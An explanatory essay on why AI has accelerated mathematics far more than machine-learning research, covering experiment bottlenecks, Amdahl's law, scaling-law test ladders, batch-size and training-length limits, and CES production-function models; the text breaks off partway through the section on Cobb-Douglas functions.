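# Research limited by thinking and research limited by experiments: how fast AI can speed up mathematics and machine learning

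## What limits the speed of research

In 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The development of AI itself sped up much less. Its pace roughly doubled at Anthropic, the only company where outsiders have measured it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A count of solved problems can't be compared directly with a rate of development, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

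Different things may limit the speed of research in mathematics and machine learning. A mathematician mostly reasons, while a machine learning researcher, who builds programs that learn from data, has to run tests on computers to find out whether an idea works. Research is *thinking-limited* when reasoning sets its pace, as in most pure mathematics, and *experiment-limited* when its pace depends largely on waiting for tests or paying for them. The *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. *Cognitive labour* is all the thinking, coding and judging that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it.

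### From conjecture to checked proof

Suppose a mathematician notices that a pattern holds in every small case she can work out, and guesses that it always holds. This guess is called a conjecture. Forming a conjecture is thinking, and so is searching for a proof, which is a chain of steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. The search may take an afternoon or thirty years. Most attempts fail, but when one does, she loses only the time she spent on it and can start the next immediately.

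Writing up the proof takes more thinking, some of it tedious. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls that what he regards as his best theorem came to him one morning as he prepared a conference talk. The proof felt obvious, so he added the result as a remark on his last slide. Writing a clean proof required only more thinking, but he never did it because he had left academia to found a company and expected to be too busy.

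The last step is checking the proof. If she has written it in a formal language, a program can verify every step, and Duraisamy notes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. If she has written it in prose, she has to wait for other mathematicians to read it, perhaps for months. This is the only real wait in the process, but the referees spend it thinking, which AI can in principle speed up, and she can build on her theorem in the meantime.

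### From proposal to adoption

A machine learning idea begins in much the same way, when a researcher suspects that a change to the training procedure would let a model reach the same skill with less computation. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps until the model does better on its data. Coming up with the idea and writing the code to try it are both thinking, though AI now does much of the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged.

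To see whether the change helps, the researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, waits for the training to finish, and compares the two. She then has to think again to interpret the comparison. The result is often ambiguous, so she adjusts the idea, runs another pair, and waits again.

Methods that work in small models can fail in large ones. Anthropic reports that in its own safety research, Claude agents found a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The method did well in the agents' experiments but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A promising change therefore has to pass tests on larger models, which take longer and cost more. If it passes, the company uses it in training its next full model, which is the longest step. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges that training each new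 generation could take months. Anthropic describes the field's routine as a cycle: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again."

*Research compute* is the computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from what a company uses to train its final model or serve customers. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run an AI model, including while it reasons about research. An AI system looking for a proof needs little besides inference compute. One that works on machine learning also needs research compute to test its ideas, and both kinds may have to come from the same stock of chips.

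Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as dependent on each other, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. So far, AI has reduced the need for researchers' time much more than the need for compute. Anthropic says that writing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute.

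### Shortage and delay

A "compute bottleneck" can mean that a laboratory has too few chips, or that a test takes weeks however many chips there are. People often treat these as one problem, but they have different remedies, and they differ in how much faster thinking would help.

The difference depends on how much of the work is *serial*, with steps that must wait for one another, and how much is *parallel*, with steps that can run at the same time. Suppose a laboratory wants to run a hundred unrelated tests, each of which occupies one machine for a day. The job takes ten days with ten machines and one day with a hundred. This is a shortage, which the laboratory can fix by buying more machines if chips are available. Now suppose a project consists of five two-week experiments, and the result of each determines what the next should be. The project takes ten weeks. This is a delay, which would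 be no shorter with more machines or with a researcher who needed no time to think between experiments.

A laboratory with enough machines can sometimes avoid a delay by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it needs. Suppose a project takes five two-week experiments in sequence, and each result could point to one of three follow-ups. If the researchers can specify all the follow-ups in advance, they can run every branch at once and finish in two weeks instead of ten. But they then have to run 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments rather than five, so their speed is limited by the number of machines they have.

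Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes two limits in its analysis of whether AI progress could speed up further AI progress. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and long training runs delay each new generation of models. Forethought thinks both would slow progress, but that better algorithms could get around them, since they have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

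AI researchers have complained both that experiments take a long time to run and that compute is scarce. In Forethought's interview study, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of those asked to imagine abundant cognitive labour named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute. Faster thinking would lengthen such a backlog. Similarly, O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that when engineering teams can write and debug tests in hours instead of days, the pressure shifts to hardware and to checking results.

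### Amdahl's law

A short formula from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, shows how much a partial speed-up is worth. Take a piece of work that used to last one unit of time. Suppose that a share *f* of it can go faster, by a factor *s*, and that the rest cannot. The slow part still takes 1 − *f*. The fast part now takes *f*/*s*. The whole therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*) without ever exceeding it.

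| Share that AI can speed up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| *f* = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

If thinking takes half of research time (*f* = 0.5), making it ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8. The limit is 2, so making thinking another ten times faster adds very little. If thinking takes 90% of the time (*f* = 0.9), that second tenfold improvement raises the overall speedup from about five to about nine.

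These shares are illustrative. The 0.9 matches Duraisamy's guess that insight and routine mathematical labour make up about 90% of what holds up pure mathematics. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy puts the share that AI can address at perhaps 30%, which would limit the speedup to a factor of about 1.4. For machine learning, the nearest thing to a source for the 0.5 is *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a set of interviews from 2024. Some participants' accounts of their work suggested that capable AI agents might automate half of researchers' current working hours. Working hours are a poor measure of calendar time, however, because a model can take all night to train without using any of the researcher's hours.

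A subject also has no fixed *f*. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October 2026 that AI made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it could often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. In Amdahl's formula, a total speed-up of 1.5 with a very large *s* implies an *f* of about one third, far below Duraisamy's 90%. Both figures are rough personal estimates, and they measure different things. Duraisamy counted all the thinking in mathematics, while the lower figure reflects only the steps that AI did well at the time, within a workflow that dynomight had barely changed. Dynomight compares this to a journey from London to Rome, where a plane ten times faster would still leave the trip to the airport and the wait to board. The speed-up in a thinking-limited subject can therefore be small while people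 do part of the thinking themselves, and much larger once they hand that part over to AI.

The same effect appears inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, likewise warns that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of the job. As the volume of code grew, people could not review it fast enough, and human review became a new bottleneck. The simple form of Amdahl's law does not account for this, because it assumes that the slow part of the work stays constant, while here faster coding created more code to review.

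Assuming fixed shares can also make the limit look lower than it is, because researchers reorganise their work when one part of it becomes much faster. Imagine a project with ten days of thinking and ten days of experiments, so that *f* is 0.5 and the limit is 2. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 10.1 days. But suppose the researchers do twenty times as much thinking as before, and by choosing and designing experiments more carefully they can drop half of them. The thinking then takes two days and the experiments take five, so the project takes seven days, a speed-up of almost 2.9. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which assumes that the work itself stays the same. How far thinking can replace experiments in this way is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about the future pace of AI research comes from different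 answers to it.

The formula also assumes that researchers don't think while they wait for experiments. Many researchers run several projects and think about one while a model for another trains. If thinking and waiting overlap completely, whichever takes longer determines the speed of research. Once the machines are always busy, faster thinking can help only by making the experiments better.

### Early statements of the distinction

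The idea that intelligence cannot hurry an experiment predates today's AI systems. The writer Kevin Kelly argued for it in *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium that had drawn replies by January 2013. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking hard enough. Kelly was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that a machine smarter than people would quickly design smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem. He accepted that such a machine was possible but denied that much would happen the day after it arrived. Experiments on living things take calendar time, and in Kelly's view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

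Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, where natural processes determine how long an experiment takes. He conceded that simulations could run much faster, but objected that someone must still check them against the real cell or atom. That objection is weak in machine learning, where the program is itself what researchers study. Machine learning experiments still take time and hardware, but no natural process such as metabolism fixes how long they take.

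Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the distinction an economic form in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows from economists the notion of marginal returns: an air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little for it. He proposes asking in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei had in mind a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and he listed five things that could still hold it back:

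- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace. Many experiments must also follow one another, so that a large project may have a minimum duration which no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
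- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, clinical trial rules and habits slow the use of new methods.
- *Physical laws.* A chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Little on this list applies to a proof, which requires no measurements or permission. The first and last items limit machine learning, because its experiments take time and need chips.

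Amodei thought that more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. His reasons could also serve as tests for other fields. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky search. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel.

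Machine learning does less well on these tests, if Anthropic's later account is right. *When AI builds itself* says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, with incremental work in between, and that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how fast, and how many, experiments can run. Anthropic gives this as a reason to expect automation, because AI is already good at incremental work. The same account also describes research limited by experiments. Both readings can be true, because AI could take over nearly all of the labour in a field while experiments still limit its speed.

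Amodei also wrote that the other factors would heavily limit what intelligence could do at first, but that over time intelligence would increasingly be used to get around them, for instance to invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow experiment on animals. In biology, getting around these limits means building a new instrument. In machine learning, a training method that needs less compute shortens the experiments researchers run to find the next method.

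## Why machine learning experiments take time and hardware

Training a language model adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next short piece of text, or token. The usual score is the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Nobody can work out a model's loss from its design alone. Researchers have partial theories of training, but the effect of most changes depends on the model's size, its data and its many settings, and the potential gain is often only a few per cent.

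*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers flowing through a model within a manageable range. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, these layers can sit before or after the main operations of each block. The original design put them after, which made training delicate, and in 2018 researchers tried putting them before. A study the next year found the new position better in most settings, but the old one better for translation with plentiful data. The question was settled only in 2020, after nearly three years of experiments, when a theoretical analysis explained why the new position helps at the start of training.

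An experiment's result can also depend on the hardware. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model in which some layers contain hundreds of small sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. The team put such layers in every second block and compared this design with versions that had them in every block. One of those versions was 3% more efficient than the team's design when measured by arithmetic operations, but 18% less efficient when measured by training time on the company's own chips.

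### The ladder of tests

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains in detail how the company takes an idea from small models to a full-sized one. Before training Beam, which has about 23 billion active parameters (those used for each token), Reflection tested every change to the method, data mixture or number format on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters.

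At each size, the team trains one model with the change and compares it with the unchanged recipe, or baseline. It fits a *scaling law* to the baseline, which is a curve relating loss *L* to training compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

Here *b* is negative, so loss falls toward *c* as compute grows but never goes below it. The team then uses the curve to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the changed model's loss. If the changed model used 100 units and the baseline would have needed 120, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.2.

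This measurement has to be precise because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. Two runs of the same recipe also differ by chance. Reflection could not distinguish efficiency changes of less than 5% from noise, and found that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little signal.

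Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so if both grow in proportion, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. By this rule, a test at 6 billion parameters takes about 400 times as much compute as one at 300 million.

Reflection accepts a change if it reliably helps across model sizes without making training unstable or hurting performance on other tests. Occasionally, the team trains the next-larger model with many proposals combined. If that model does as well as the curve predicted, it becomes the new baseline. Microsoft AI also adds accepted changes to its next baseline and repeats the process. Researchers can test many ideas at once within a round, but they can't start a round until the previous one ends.

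These predictions can be very accurate. Reflection reports that Beam's base model matched its predicted performance and that the recipe scaled predictably across a ten-thousandfold range of compute. But researchers still have to train larger models to check the predictions. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute, yet argues that small runs alone can never establish that such a prediction will hold.

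### Why a trick can fade as models grow

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. The standard one is AdamW, and in many papers researchers have proposed replacements that they say train a model up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims had come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing just AdamW's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made training with a widely used recipe for a small model up to twice as fast.

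Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation for the fading gains. The best learning rate changes with the size of the model, and searching for it again at large sizes takes too much compute, so a new optimiser may look worse there because its settings are wrong. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. With these rules, three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly. Wen and colleagues had tuned their models carefully up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest, so the two results may be compatible. We can't tell from either result what happens in a model a hundred times larger.

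Small models are also much more sensitive to their settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings, 7.9% came close to the best result in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. If a researcher tries only a few settings on a tiny model, the result may therefore reflect how lucky those choices were.

In other cases the best choice changes with size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how often to repeat a limited collection of text. Models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes through the data than with 24, while models with 80 million parameters did better with 24. Reflection faced a related problem because its final run repeated much of its code and scientific text, but a small test run would normally be too short to repeat anything. The team therefore shrank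 the data for each small model so that its run repeated the data about as often as the final run would.

Some faults barely appear until a model is large. Reflection notes that the system for assigning tokens to experts can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training. Researchers can't test a fix on a small model that doesn't have the fault.

### Why a training run has a minimum length

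Training uses gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, calculates small adjustments to the parameters that would have reduced the loss on that batch, and makes them. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until this one is finished. The figures in Reflection's report imply that Beam's pretraining took about 470,000 such steps, at roughly five seconds each. Finishing in a day would have required each step to take less than a fifth of a second.

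A laboratory can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, which it can divide among more chips. This works well at first, because a batch twice as large gives a more reliable direction. Eventually the extra text mostly repeats what the rest of the batch has already shown. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two quantities: the least data that can reach a given loss, *D*<sub>min</sub>, and the fewest steps that can reach it, *S*<sub>min</sub>. Their ratio, *D*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>, is the *critical batch size*, *B*<sub>crit</sub>. With a batch of size *B*, training needs

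data = *D*<sub>min</sub> (1 + *B*/*B*<sub>crit</sub>) and steps = *S*<sub>min</sub> (1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*).

| Batch size | Data needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

Raising the batch size from the critical batch size to ten times that, with ten times as many chips, makes the run only about 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the compute. The formula fits the measurements of Bergsma and colleagues reasonably well, though less well for very small batches.

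The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, so longer runs can use more chips, but it grows more slowly than the data. Bergsma and colleagues quote an earlier fit, from a model of 302 million parameters, in which it rises roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. On that fit, a hundred times more data raises the critical batch size about ninefold and the minimum number of steps about elevenfold. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that model size itself has little effect on the number of steps.

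Better batch-size schedules can save some training steps. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is near zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training produced a slightly better one-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer steps.

Each step also takes time because the chips have to exchange results. If a thousand chips share a batch, each calculates its own adjustment, and they must combine these before continuing. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that when chips split only the batch, each must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however many chips take part. Adding chips therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does but not the data it receives. The layers of the model must also run one after another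 within each step.

They estimated that, for a three-month run on 2024 technology, this traffic would begin to leave chips idle above 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations, and that delays would make a run above 10<sup>31</sup> infeasible. Wider and shallower models or much larger batches could raise these limits. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, Beam's pretraining used only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the tests on its ladder used far fewer. Communication limits therefore matter mainly for the largest runs. Many ordinary experiments could finish sooner with more chips, so their length is due at least as much to a shortage of chips as to unavoidable delay.

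Buying more chips could save less time if text becomes scarce. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied models trained many times on the same data and found that they did best with unusually small batches, which require many more steps. Extrapolating to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, Min estimated that training to near the best stopping point could take over 20 years. No company would train a model for that long, and the extrapolation starts from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. But in Min's experiments, a small batch on fewer chips could beat a larger batch on more chips even when both had the same training time.

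### How long runs last and where the compute goes

Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. A further stage, in which the model practised tasks and learned from the outcomes, took four weeks on about 10,500 chips. This stage starts from the model that pretraining produces, so the two had to run in sequence and took nearly eight weeks in total.

The largest models take longer to train. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029.

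The nine-month limit arises because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose these improve at a continuous yearly rate *g*, that a run can use only the chips and methods available when it starts, and that the company wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of *L* years then delivers effective compute proportional to *L*e<sup>−*gL*</sup>, which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. With these figures, *g* is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to about 4.6 months. Faster research would give companies a reason to train for less time, but shorter runs on the same chips would also mean less raw computation per model.

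Final training runs use only a small part of the computing budget for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while researchers fix faults or wait between runs.

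More hardware would relieve the shortage, but it arrives slowly compared with the pace of a research project. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and expected a site in Wisconsin to perform over 225 a month by the end of 2027. That is a tenfold increase in about two years, or roughly a third more every three months if growth were steady. A group of AI researchers that planned all its work in an afternoon would still have nearly the same machines for months.

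### A project of ten experiments

A project might consist of ten experiments, each depending on the one before. If each experiment takes three weeks, after two weeks of thinking, the project takes 50 weeks. If AI made the thinking instantaneous and changed nothing else, the project would take 30 weeks, a speed-up of 1.67 by Amdahl's law.

The table shows what happens if better design also halves the number of experiments or their length. The last column adds a final training run that nobody can shorten. It takes eight weeks, about as long as Beam's two main stages.

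| Change | Project length | Speed-up | Speed-up including final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × (2 + 3) = 50 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| Half as many experiments | 5 × (2 + 3) = 25 weeks | 2 | 1.76 |
| Experiments half as long | 10 × (2 + 1.5) = 35 weeks | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Instant thinking | 10 × 3 = 30 weeks | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Instant thinking, half as many experiments | 5 × 3 = 15 weeks | 3.33 | 2.52 |
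| Instant thinking, experiments half as long | 10 × 1.5 = 15 weeks | 3.33 | 2.52 |
| Instant thinking, half as many and half as long | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 weeks | 6.67 | 3.74 |

Halving the number of experiments without speeding up thinking saves more time than making thinking instant, because each avoided experiment also saves the two weeks of thinking before it. Combining faster thinking with fewer or shorter experiments saves the most time. With instant thinking and half as many experiments, each half as long, the final training run takes up just over half of the remaining 15.5 weeks.

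### Ways to save experiments

The most direct way to save time and hardware is to use smaller models. Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. But they had to try 256 settings at each size to estimate a law accurately. With 64 the estimate was imprecise, and with 4 or 16 they could not make one at all. This may explain why Reflection, which did its heavy tuning on smaller models and used a formula to set the rest, saw so little signal in its smallest ones. A search over hundreds of settings suits a laboratory that needs results quickly, because the runs don't depend on one another and can all happen at once.

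Using this approach, Lourie and colleagues returned to the dispute over where to place normalisation layers. They trained over a thousand small models, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and their results favoured the placement the field had adopted. But they already knew the answer, and interpreting the results required judgement. One way of extending the curves favoured the old placement at sizes beyond those they tested. They gave this little weight because small errors grow quickly when a curve extends far past its data.

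They also warn that their method does not carry over to research on training data, because two models with the same loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data. Other work is more encouraging. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 runs, found that small models ranked data collections poorly at standard learning rates, where their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of larger models. At very small learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), small models predicted the ranking of 25 data collections for a one-billion-parameter model, using 0.01% of that model's compute. However, ranking collections is easier than predicting how much each will help, and a billion parameters is still small.

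Stopping unpromising runs early saves time too, but it can discard good ideas. The learning rate usually falls in the last part of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times during this period. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), AdamW started behind SOAP, a newer optimiser, but overtook it in longer training. Early stopping is therefore safest for runs that have clearly failed and least useful for choosing between two good methods.

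Researchers can also choose experiments better, so that each one rules out more possibilities. Controlled tests are needed to determine how well AI does this. Reflection's bundling is a simple example of a better choice. Testing many changes together takes fewer large runs than testing each alone, and it shows whether the changes interfere with each other. But if the bundle performs worse than expected, the team has to run more tests to find out which change caused the problem.

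More efficient code runs the same experiment faster on the same chips. During Beam's pretraining, the chips did useful arithmetic at 21% of their theoretical maximum rate, so perfect code could have made the pretraining at most 4.8 times faster, and no real program reaches that limit. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

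A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency does not increase their number. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and in Forethought's view it hasn't. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it is weaker evidence about a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew quickly over those ten years and some statistical work suggests that algorithmic gains depend on that growth.

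Theory helps most when researchers can use it to carry a result from one size to another. Qiu and colleagues used scaling rules in place of a search for good settings that would have taken too much compute in a large model, and Bergsma and colleagues predicted another setting across a thousandfold range of compute. In both cases the researchers still had to train models to check the predictions. Qiu and colleagues also found that, with some optimisers, the best learning rate for models of realistic size drifted from the theoretical prediction, and they had to make further corrections.

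Simulation saves a lot of time in engineering but less in machine learning, because a training run is already a computation, and simulating it exactly takes as much arithmetic as running it. Forethought mentions an extreme version, in which countless AI systems work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, and dismisses it as impractical. It takes less computation to simulate only the system that trains the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to study how far training could spread across chips, because a real experiment would have needed millions of them. The simulator could estimate how fully the chips would be used, but not how much the model would learn.

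### Work that needs few large runs

Some improvements do not require a new model. A researcher can rewrite a model's instructions, give it a search engine or a calculator, or build a program that lets several copies check one another's work. The researcher can test such a change by running the existing model on many tasks at the same time, and often has the result within hours. Faster thinking can therefore speed up this work far more than pretraining. Forethought lists these changes, called scaffolding, as one of several possible routes to better AI and argues that it is enough for one route to avoid the compute limit. It is uncertain how much scaffolding can improve AI, because it starts from the abilities the model gained in training.

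Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems, also used to take little compute. Wen and colleagues note that pretraining made up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Small adjustments, such as teaching a model a new format from a few thousand examples, still take little compute, but large-scale practice on tasks takes much more. Beam's four weeks of such practice used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as its pretraining, and Reflection's results were still improving as it added compute.

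## Economic models of thinking and experiments as inputs

Amdahl's law doesn't account for researchers' ability to replace experiments with thinking, or the reverse. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, a formula for calculating an activity's output from the amounts of its inputs. A factory's inputs are usually workers and machines. In AI research, the inputs are cognitive labour and research compute, and the output is the pace at which AI software improves.

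### Constant elasticity of substitution

Most of the debate uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

*Y* = [*aL*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*K*<sup>*p*</sup>]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

*Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is cognitive labour and *K* is research compute. Each is a multiple of its present value, so all three equal 1 today. The weight on labour is *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. Starting from today's values, 1% more labour raises the pace by *a*%, and 1% more compute raises it by (1 − *a*)%.

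The exponent *p*, which many papers write as ρ, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution* is σ = 1/(1 − *p*). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. When σ is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, in Kwa's comparison, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is very large, they are like butter and margarine. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 (so *p* is negative) and substitutes if σ is above 1.

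With *K* = 1 and *p* = −1, the formula becomes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with labour as the part that speeds up. Values of *p* between −1 and 0 describe research in which thinking can replace experiments more easily than under Amdahl's law.

### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Suppose a laboratory cannot get more compute, while AI supplies more and more labour. *K* stays at 1, so

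*Y* = [*aL*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

If *p* is negative, *L*<sup>*p*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The labour term vanishes, and the pace approaches a ceiling:

*Y*<sub>max</sub> = (1 − *a*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. With *p* = −0.4, it is 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. In that case even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could not make progress six times faster than today. The table shows how the pace approaches these ceilings, and includes *p* = 0, which has no ceiling, for comparison.

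| Labour, as a multiple of today's | Pace if *p* = −0.4 | Pace if *p* = −0.2 | Pace if *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

At ten times today's labour, the three columns are close together, so a company whose AI has multiplied its labour a few times would learn little from its own record about whether a ceiling exists. At a thousand times, the columns differ widely. With *p* = −0.4, a further 1% of labour then raises the pace by only 0.06%, compared with 0.5% at the start.

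### The same formula for mathematics

Experiments matter much less in mathematics. If their weight is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the ceiling becomes 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, at *p* = −0.2, and about 1,800 at *p* = −0.4.

These figures are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the weight of 0.05, and doubling it to 0.1 would cut the higher ceiling from 3.2 million to 100,000. Mathematicians would need about 34 billion times today's labour to get halfway to the 3.2 million ceiling. Mathematical progress also has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what progressing a million times faster would mean.

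The formula is more useful for amounts of labour that AI might plausibly supply. Ten times the labour would make mathematics about 8.5 times faster and machine learning about 2.4 to 2.8 times faster. A thousand times the labour would make mathematics 250 to 500 times faster and machine learning 5 to 10 times faster, so the speedup would be about fifty times as large in mathematics. We would expect such a gap if the need for experiments explains why AI has advanced mathematics so much faster than its own development. But the gap follows from the assumed weights, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

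### Cobb-Douglas and Greenblatt's exponents

As *p* approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the CES formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *L*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

This function has no ceiling. Each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by the same factor, 10<sup>*a*</sup>, however much labour there already is.

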